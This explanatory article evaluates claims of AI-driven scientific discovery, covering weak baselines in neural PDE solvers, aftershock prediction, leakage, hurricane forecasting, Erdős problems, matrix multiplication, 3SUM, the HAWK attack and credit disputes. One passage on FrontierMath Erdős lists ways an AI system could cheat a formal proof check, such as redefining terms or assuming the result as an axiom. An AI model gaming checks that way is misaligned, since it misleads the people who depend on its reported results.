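The best evidence on unfair comparisons concerns partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's speed vary in space and time. Conventional solvers calculate the solution step by step on a grid, and many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it faster.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research of this kind on fluids and related problems. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article available by 1 April 2023 that compared a machine-learning solver with a conventional one on speed or amount of computation, and kept 82 of 358 candidates. Of the 82, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four claimed that it did worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

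They then checked the main claim of each of the 76 against two rules:

- **Compare at equal accuracy or equal running time.** A conventional solver can also run faster if the user accepts a larger error. Comparing a rough network with a highly accurate solver ignores this.
- **Compare with an efficient method.** Some conventional solvers are orders of magnitude faster than others on the same equation.

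Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. Articles that passed tended to report smaller gains, such as twofold or fourfold, while one that failed claimed a millionfold speedup.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In nine, the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one. In seven, it beat the machine-learning method. These are five of the ten:

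| Problem | Published claim for machine learning | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Incompressible flow in two dimensions (another method) | 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection (a substance carried by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
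| Poisson's equation, which often arises in fluid simulations | Up to 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger baseline in the first row used a grid of 7 × 7 cells instead of 64 × 64 and did a more elaborate calculation in each cell. For the second row, another group had already reached a consistent result on different hardware.

Researchers also tend not to report unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers at this task. Only 8% mentioned its relative speed in the abstract, and 12% mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform conventional solvers, 80% reported this in the abstract. A reader who counts the results reported in abstracts will therefore get too favourable a picture, even if every comparison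 is fair.

The 79% covers only articles in one field, up to early 2023, that claimed to beat an older method, so it isn't an error rate for AI in science as a whole or for solvers published since. The review left out weather and climate, and problems that involve inferring causes from measurements, where McGreivy and Hakim say physics-informed networks have had some success. Two specialists made all the judgements, but measured running times from the repeated comparisons support them.

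### How a thousandfold speed-up can shrink

In this example with invented numbers, a conventional solver simulates a flow on a grid of 512 × 512 cells in 1,000 seconds, with an error of 0.01%. A neural network takes one second and has an error of 0.64%. The press release says that AI is 1,000 times faster, which is true of these two runs.

Now let the conventional solver make the same error as the network. For a common type of solver, the error and the running time depend on the number of cells along each side, *n*, as follows:

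error ∝ 1/*n*² and time ∝ *n*³

The running time grows with the cube of *n* because there are *n*² cells and a finer grid needs more, shorter time steps. Using 64 cells per side instead of 512 makes *n* eight times smaller, so the error becomes 64 times larger (0.64%) and the running time 512 times shorter (about two seconds).

| Method | Error | Time | Compared with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
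| Conventional solver, 512 × 512 | 0.01% | 1,000 s | 1,000 times slower |
| Neural network | 0.64% | 1 s | – |
| Same conventional solver, 64 × 64 | 0.64% | 2 s | 2 times slower |
| More efficient conventional solver | 0.64% | 0.2 s | 5 times faster |

Applying the first rule reduces the gain from 1,000-fold to twofold. The last row also applies the second rule. It assumes that a specialist knows of a solver ten times as efficient, and the network performs worse than that solver.

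Training the network also takes time. If the researchers ran the accurate solver 1,000 times to produce training data, that took a million seconds. The network saves about one second per run compared with the 64 × 64 grid, so it would have to run about a million times to make up for that. This may be worthwhile for a design program that calls the solver constantly, but not for a laboratory that needs 50 simulations.

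A reader could ask the same questions about THOR's 400-fold speed-up. The most useful one is how fast the older method runs when it is allowed as much error as THOR. A graph of error against running time for both methods would show this, if the researchers have plotted one.

### Two parameters instead of 13,451

A weak baseline can also make a method look more accurate than it is, or hide that a simpler method would work as well. On 29 August 2018, *Nature*'s news service ran the headline "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". DeVries and colleagues had trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the surrounding area into cells. For each cell, the network took 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock, and estimated the probability of aftershocks there.

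The researchers measured performance by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without them. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the classical measure.

Seven months later, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got the same AUC from this formula:

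probability = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ *x*)])

Here *x* is a single measure of the change in stress, such as the sum of the sizes of its components. The formula is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with two adjustable numbers, β₀ and β₁.

The network had 13,451 weights and constants, which readers can confirm from its layout of 12 inputs, six layers of 50 nodes and one output. The first layer has 12 × 50 weights plus 50 constants, or 650. Each of the next five layers has 50 × 50 + 50, or 2,550, and the output has 50 + 1, or 51. The total is 650 + 5 × 2,550 + 51 = 13,451.

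Mignan and Broccardo reproduced the network's score but pointed out that Coulomb stress was a weak comparison. DeVries and colleagues had noted in 2018 that several simple stress measures explained most of what their network did. Largely the same team had reported in 2017 that such measures reached an AUC of about 0.85 without a neural network. The network did improve on Coulomb stress, but the improvement came from choosing a better measure of stress.

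Mignan and Broccardo then dropped stress, because researchers can't measure it directly and have to estimate it from uncertain assumptions. They used the distance from the rupture and the average slip of the fault, which are available soon after an earthquake. Their formula has three adjustable numbers and reached an AUC of 0.86. For a slip of one metre, it gives a probability of 71% at 10 kilometres and 19% at 100 kilometres.

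Those percentages are useful for ranking cells but are not real-world odds. The models learned from data balanced between cells with and without aftershocks, but most real cells have none. Only 5.4% of the cells that the neural network rated above 50% had aftershocks, and the simple formulas did no better, so none of these models "nails" the prediction. Mignan and Broccardo had shown that deep learning was unnecessary for this task, though they still thought it was transforming many fields, including statistical seismology.

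### Leakage

A comparison with a strong baseline can still be wrong if information about the answers reached the model during training. Researchers call this leakage, and AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* likens it to giving away the answers before an exam.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 100 cases and that 40 of them were also in the training data. A neural network with thousands of weights can memorise those 40 and get them all right. If it gets 36 of the other 60 right (60%), it scores 76% overall. A regression with three coefficients has too few to memorise individual cases, and it gets 68% on old and new cases alike. The network therefore scores eight points higher on the test, even though it is eight points worse on new cases. Leakage like this tends to favour the more complicated model, which is usually the one the news story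 is about.

Duplicates are only one form of leakage. A model that predicts high blood pressure might have access to a list of the patient's medicines, including pills for high blood pressure. Researchers might fill in missing values using the training and test data together, which carries information from one to the other. They might also train a model on data from after the events it is supposed to predict.

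Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running list of studies that have found such errors. Their *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) reported 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, when the table on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* was last updated, the count had risen to 648 papers in 30 fields.

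The increase doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common, because the list grows whenever someone audits another field. The totals don't give a rate either. The share of affected papers varies widely between audits, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in one on law. An affected paper may still have reached a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves checked research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did this better than logistic regression. All four had leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of them.

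According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. A journalist can't rule out leakage, but can ask how the researchers separated the training data from the test data and whether anyone outside the team has run the code. A test on events that happened after training ended is more reassuring than the answer to either question.

### A claim that passes

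Hurricane forecasts provide such a test, because forecasters have to publish them before anyone knows where the storm will go. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that three-day forecasts from its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, were on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. The model is a neural network trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It predicts many possible futures for each storm, up to 15 days ahead.

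The company's own test covered storms from 2023 and 2024. To guard against leakage, the developers retrained the model for each test year using only data up to the end of the year before, according to a description quoted in the referees' reports, which *Nature* released as *Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026).

The US National Hurricane Center provides a tougher test. It issues an official forecast every six hours and, after each season, compares its forecasts and the leading models' with the paths that storms took. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, published the results for 2025. They measure skill as

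skill = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

where *e*_f is the forecast's error and *e*_b is the error of a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and what this one is doing now. In the Atlantic, the official two-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 53 nautical miles, and their skill was 72%. The simple baseline must therefore have missed by about 190.

Beating that baseline would prove little, so the important comparison is with the official forecasts. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports 2026 results up to 6 September.

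| Season | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better from 12 hours to three days ahead | Official forecasts better at 12 hours and four days, otherwise about level |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Official forecasts among the best throughout; DeepMind the best single model up to two days |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | About level, with a consensus of several models ahead of both |

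Several features make this comparison strong. The 2025 report scores every method on the same forecasts, so no model can gain by skipping difficult storms. If a model's latest run would have missed the forecasters' deadline, the scorers use an earlier run and adjust it to the storm's current position. DeepMind's model was compared with expert forecasters who could consult many models, including DeepMind's. The results also include the cases where DeepMind's model did worse.

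Three of the people who compiled these results, John Cangialosi, Jonathan Martinez and James Franklin, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, which gives them an interest in the model's success. But Cangialosi works for the hurricane centre and Franklin used to, so those two were also reporting that a model had beaten their current or former employer. The centre's main benchmarks for path and strength were in use long before DeepMind's model existed.

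The samples are small. The 2025 comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's forecasts weren't yet available. The 2026 figures include no Atlantic hurricanes because the season's first, Isaias, formed in October (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana. That result is consistent with the longer record, but a single storm is weak evidence.

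Lowry explains that forecasters also knowingly give up some accuracy to avoid large changes every six hours, because officials may be deciding whether to evacuate a coast. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had by far the lowest track errors, but at first they shifted far more than the official ones.

One referee objected that the *Nature* manuscript compared the average of many DeepMind forecasts with a single run of a conventional model. Averaging usually reduces error, so the comparison would favour DeepMind. The objection applies less to the hurricane centre's results, because the strongest competing forecasts there include consensus forecasts, which combine several models.

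The claim that the method is new needs more qualification. DeepMind's model generates its range of forecasts with a technique called functional generative networks. Another referee pointed out that the manuscript seemed to introduce this technique for the first time, although the team had described it in a 2025 preprint. The referee repeated the complaint after the revision. The same referee thought the training and testing on cyclones were new enough on their own.

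That part probably matters for predicting a storm's strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested a general weather model built with the same technique on 53 storms. The model forecast the storms' paths well but underestimated their winds.

Specialised training may not be the only remedy. A referee had asked why DeepMind needed to train one model for both the weather and cyclones, instead of adding a separate step to a good weather model. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) did something much like the referee's alternative. They added a simple correction to an existing European AI model that had badly underestimated storms' strength, and its forecasts of wind speed and central pressure became competitive with the best operational ones. A language model, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the correction in a few hours from a small number of prompts by one scientist.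 The correction has not yet been tested on a full season of live forecasts, but any new claim about predicting a storm's strength should now include a comparison with it.

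## Checking whether a result in mathematics or computing is new

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the news is usually a proof, a counterexample or an algorithm. Nobody can score a theorem against a season of storms, so the fourth check takes an announcement's claims about novelty and credit separately:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Was it unknown before?
3. Is the technique new?
4. What did people contribute?

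A proof checker, such as Lean, is software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can show that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. Lean would accept a proof of Pythagoras's theorem just as it would accept a proof nobody had seen before, and it does not record who first came up with the proof.

Even for the first question, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 open problems for testing AI systems and list ways a system could cheat. It could prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, or assume the result as an axiom. They check submissions with Comparator, a program maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator catches the first two tricks by comparing each submission with a trusted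 copy of the statement and its definitions, and the third by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms. It can't check whether the trusted copy captures the original question. For example, one problem in a similar collection concerns the "density" of a set, a word with several definitions. An AI agent from Google DeepMind disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

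### The ten problems GPT-5 was said to have solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website that lists them and marks each one "open" or "solved".

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reconstructs what happened when OpenAI staff used the list. On 12 October 2025, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" problem 339, he wrote, by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten problems that were "listed as open", and partial progress on eleven others. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them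 open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he hadn't seen a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found other people's proofs in papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. The technology site The Decoder reported that most of the other original posts also disappeared and that the researchers admitted the mistake.

The error was changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". The phrase "found solutions" made the error harder to notice, because it can mean either working solutions out or looking them up. Bubeck's first post made clear which he meant.

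Some of the criticism then went too far. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But according to Bubeck's post, the model recognised, at least for problem 339, that the solution was an old one. The people announcing the work made the false claim. GPT-5 had also done something useful by finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed.

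### How mathematicians now look for earlier solutions

The same mistake happened again two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used a language model on batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time an AI had by itself solved an Erdős problem that humans hadn't. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

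By 4 January 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Barreto had a second AI tool formally check the proof's logic, and this time a group of motivated people looked for an older proof and found none. For an obscure problem, a correct proof and an unsuccessful search of this kind are about the best evidence available.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a community wiki that records what AI contributed to each Erdős problem. In August 2026, Bloom's site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. The solved total doesn't measure AI successes, because it includes problems that people solved over the decades, and a problem can move from "open" to "solved" just because someone found an old paper. The site made 111 such changes between January 2024 and August 2025.

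Two Google DeepMind projects give a better idea of how often problems marked "open" have already been solved. In January 2026, a team led by the company reported using its Gemini model to go through 700 such problems. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of those 13 answers were already in print.

In May, another team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems. The proofs were fine, but the count depended on what the team called a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same one. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. A fifth was the one that depended on the meaning of "density". The other two remain open because the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant.

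Searching for a problem by name often isn't enough, because a paper may prove the same statement for another purpose and never mention Erdős. Gemini, for example, found a solution to Erdős problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. A reader can describe the result to a chatbot with web access, ask for any earlier proof of the same or a stronger statement, and open every paper it names. Finding nothing is weak evidence of novelty for a forgotten problem, but stronger evidence for a famous one, because many specialists would have noticed a solution.

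### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

Prior work can also be hard to recognise when it solves the problem under slightly different conditions. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

The school method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the answer, or 64 in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method can multiply two of them with seven block multiplications. Each block multiplication takes seven multiplications by the same method, for a total of 49.

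But Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968. To get *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂, he started from

(*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) = *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + *b*₂*b*₁

and subtracted the first and last terms. The first depends only on the row and the last only on the column, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices that means two multiplications for each of 16 entries, plus eight for the rows and eight for the columns, which makes 48. Abraham Waksman got this down to 46 in 1970.

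Both methods assume that *b*₂*a*₂ equals *a*₂*b*₂. This is true of numbers, including complex ones, but usually false of matrices.

| Method | Multiplications | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | None |
| Strassen (1969), used twice | 49 | None |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | The order of multiplication doesn't matter |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | The order doesn't matter, and halving is possible |
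| AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers are allowed |

The condition matters because 4×4 methods are mainly used on much bigger matrices. A program cuts the big matrix into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, applies the method to the blocks, and repeats this inside each block. Winograd's and Waksman's methods fail at the first step because the blocks are themselves matrices, and the order in which matrices are multiplied can change the result. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods still work. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds take 49⁵ (about 282 million) multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁵ (about 255 million) with AlphaEvolve's.

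That is 10% fewer multiplications, but a program may not run 10% faster, because additions and moving data also take time. Theorists have found methods that need far fewer multiplications on enormous matrices, but these are impractical.

AlphaEvolve's developers called the method the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years "in this setting". This is accurate if the reader knows that the setting is complex matrices and a method that works on blocks. "AI finds the fastest way to multiply 4×4 matrices" would be false, because Waksman's method uses only 46 multiplications, fewer than AlphaEvolve's, for the same complex matrices. "AI beats Strassen's 1969 method by one multiplication" is just as short and is true. Waksman's lower count is not a reason to dismiss AlphaEvolve's result, because his method doesn't work on blocks.

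On the fourth question, the blog post *AI discovers “X”* objects that the process depended heavily on people. AlphaEvolve was given the matrix problem as a continuous optimisation task that gradient-based methods could handle, and language models then proposed changes to the score, the settings and other parts of the search. The post also quotes the developers' acknowledgement that the mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Tao suggested problems and advised on how to set them up. The acknowledgement refers to "most" of a batch of open problems, so it doesn't show that either of them chose this one. The point about how the search worked still holds. A language model improved a search program, which then found the 48 multiplications.

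People had argued about the same division of labour in December 2023, over AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch. It had found larger cap sets in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points in a certain grid, with no three in a line. In *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, Marcus objected to DeepMind's publicity, which said that the system had solved a notoriously hard challenge. Human mathematicians had to write code for each problem, and the language model had a narrow role inside a larger system. He did not object to the paper, whose title accurately called the method program search with large language models. His criticism of how the company assigned the credit was fair, but the cap sets were still new.

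### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and for decades nobody could do substantially better. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Because nobody could lower either exponent, computer scientists hypothesized that no algorithm could, and they used these hypotheses as evidence that many other problems were hard.

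*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. It shows how to solve 3SUM in *n*^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in *n*^2.9995, up to constant factors. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, computer scientists at Columbia University and MIT, then simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

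The improvement in speed is tiny. For a billion numbers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the gain would be less than 2% even ignoring the constant factors, which the authors call enormous. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the lower exponent alone to double the speed. A report that AI had sped up route planning would be wrong. The result matters because it overturned two assumptions that a large part of the field relied on.

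Most of the ideas were old. Earlier researchers had shown that 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to calculating a chosen set of entries in the product of an *N* × *D* matrix and a *D* × *N* matrix, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. They published these reductions as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. But a reduction also works as an algorithm, so a fast way to solve the matrix problem also gives a fast way to solve 3SUM and shortest paths.

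Suppose someone wants *N*²/√*D* of the product's *N*² entries. Calculating them one at a time takes *D* multiplications per entry, or *N*²√*D* in total. Calculating the whole product with the best methods takes slightly more than *N*² operations. Claude's algorithm, with the paper's improvements, takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063, which is less than one operation per entry of the full product.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, make it easier to see which part was new. They start from an identity based on one that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. Then

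*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ = Σ [(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

where the sum runs over *j* = 1, 2, 3. Each bracket multiplies out to (*x*₁ + *x*₂)*y*ⱼ + *x*₁*q*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ. Over the three brackets, the first terms cancel against the product at the end, the second terms add up to zero because the *q*s do, and the third terms are the answer.

This identity replaces two multiplications with seven, but it holds for any *x*s and *y*s, and they can be chosen so that *k* different entries share each of the six products in the sum. Only the last product has to be computed separately for each entry. The same formula works on blocks, where the ordinary method splits each entry of the answer into two products of half the length. Sharing reduces the number of products per entry from two to 1 + 6/*k*, which is about 1.07 when *k* = 81, the smallest value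 Karingula and Lovett use in their main theorem.

Sharing products between entries can't by itself bring the total number of products below *N*², because each of the *N*² entries needs a product that no other entry uses. The new idea is to calculate only the products that the wanted entries need. The proof has to show that the wanted entries, wherever they lie, share enough products to keep the total low.

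Alman and Vassilevska Williams say in a footnote that they had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The new part is therefore skipping the unneeded work in a method built on Schönhage's identity, which has the right pattern of sharing. A sceptic could call that a recombination of work from 1981 and 1982, but experts in exactly this area had looked for it and missed it.

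### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

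Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore makes the scheme 2⁶⁴ times easier to break, or about 18 billion billion times.

Readers can tell that this attack was new without a proof checker or a list of open problems. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK for such attacks. Its designers had more reason than anyone to point out an error or an earlier publication, but they withdrew the scheme the next day. No one had deployed it yet, so the attack put no real signatures at risk. Whether the attack used a new technique and how much the researcher contributed are separate questions. The phrase "one researcher" gives the number of people but not what that person did.

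### Who gets the credit

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, without taking time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. If they are right, the announcement of a new result may not show how much of the technique is old.

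A week later, the statement had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen works for one of the companies concerned, but his example, the classification of finite simple groups, does run to thousands of pages.

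The medallists wrote days after a dispute over credit. On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. *Mathematics Just Got Its First Taste of the AI Job-Pocalypse* (Wright, 2026) reports that many mathematicians accused the company of steamrolling two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were about to publish progress on a related problem. OpenAI, which says it acted in good faith, offered Buckmaster partial credit but tried to leave out Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. The dispute is about the fourth question and is no reason to doubt the answer to the first.

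Mathematicians had proposed rules for such cases in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They ask authors to disclose the tools they used, make an active effort to credit sources, and say openly when they can't trace an idea. They want companies to stop using press releases and blog posts as a substitute for peer review. They also say that only humans can be authors, because authors take responsibility for a result as well as credit. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

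Not all companies follow the rule on authorship. OpenAI listed itself as the author of its May 2026 paper on one of Erdős's best-known problems. Anthropic lists Claude as an author on papers, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a Quanta article from November. Neither byline shows who chose the problem, wrote the prompts or checked the output.

The 3SUM paper does better. Its two human authors, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, take full responsibility and state in the abstract what Claude found and what they added. But a follow-up by Karingula and Lovett soon attributed the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, as ordinary citation practice requires, without mentioning that Claude discovered the algorithm. Karingula and Lovett do disclose that AI agents helped with their own simplification. A journalist who read only this later paper would underrate Claude's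 part.

### Were the summer's results less new than they seemed?

Gebru and Bender argue in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (September 2026) that AI companies promoted a run of mathematical breakthroughs and security incidents to make their products look like early forms of general intelligence. They also say the mathematical results were less novel than they appeared. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist and well-known critic of the industry, and Emily Bender is a linguist who holds that "AI" isn't a coherent category.

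The charge can mean that the results were already known, which was true of GPT-5's ten problems but not of the best-known results of 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so nobody already had a disproof. On 19 July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Claude Fable 5 had discovered. Because the counterexample is explicit, anyone can check it with routine algebra.

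It can also mean that the techniques were old, and that criticism has more merit. Bloom, who corrected OpenAI in 2025, judges that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward variations on well-known techniques. But he exempts three, including unit distance. These were famous problems that had been the subject of many papers, and he and Adamczewski call their solution "a watershed moment". For unit distance, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the September statement, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

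Later results make it harder to defend the broader suggestion that this was mostly marketing. The 3SUM algorithm followed in October. Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that it did not affect the strong exponential time hypothesis, and thought that refuting that hypothesis might take other techniques. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which also disproves the strong version. On 20 November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts this proof among dozens of solutions to open problems within a few months. Gebru and Bender couldn't have known about any of these results, but a reader who applies their verdict to these results now would be dismissing new mathematics.

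Their complaint about publicity is stronger, because companies often withhold what outsiders need to answer the third and fourth questions. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) points out that OpenAI released a batch of results in October without describing the procedure or the failure rate. DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American.

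The failure rate matters because a company can announce its successes without reporting its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their 68 problems to measure that rate. They chose the problems in advance for interest and difficulty, gave five AI systems a budget of up to $300 per problem, and reported every outcome. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four systems solved none.

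## Checking whether a laboratory discovery is new

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" in the DNA of viruses. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had known about it for more than a year.

Claims like this are harder to check than a theorem. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI-enabled discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. Software can check a proof, but someone has to make a compound and measure it, and may still misidentify it. Other laboratories may also have the same result in an unpublished draft. The fifth check therefore asks:

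1. Does a database, a publication or the model's training data already contain the same object, or a nearly identical one?
2. Has anyone made it, and did they identify it correctly?
3. What did people know before they prompted the model?

### What Claude found

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. It comes from jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. Its gene is next to a partner gene and an array, a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic calls the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

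The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores short sequences. The cell copies them into RNA guides, which lead a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that only a few other systems share ART's features, and that all of them are programmable.

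*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) has a broader title than the exact claim supports. The article quotes a passage in which the company acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and the partner protein. The novelty claim is therefore about which things sit next to each other in the DNA.

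*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report behind the announcement, explains why Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used a language model. A conventional program for searching genomes sorts sequences by features someone listed in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. A person can spot such oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

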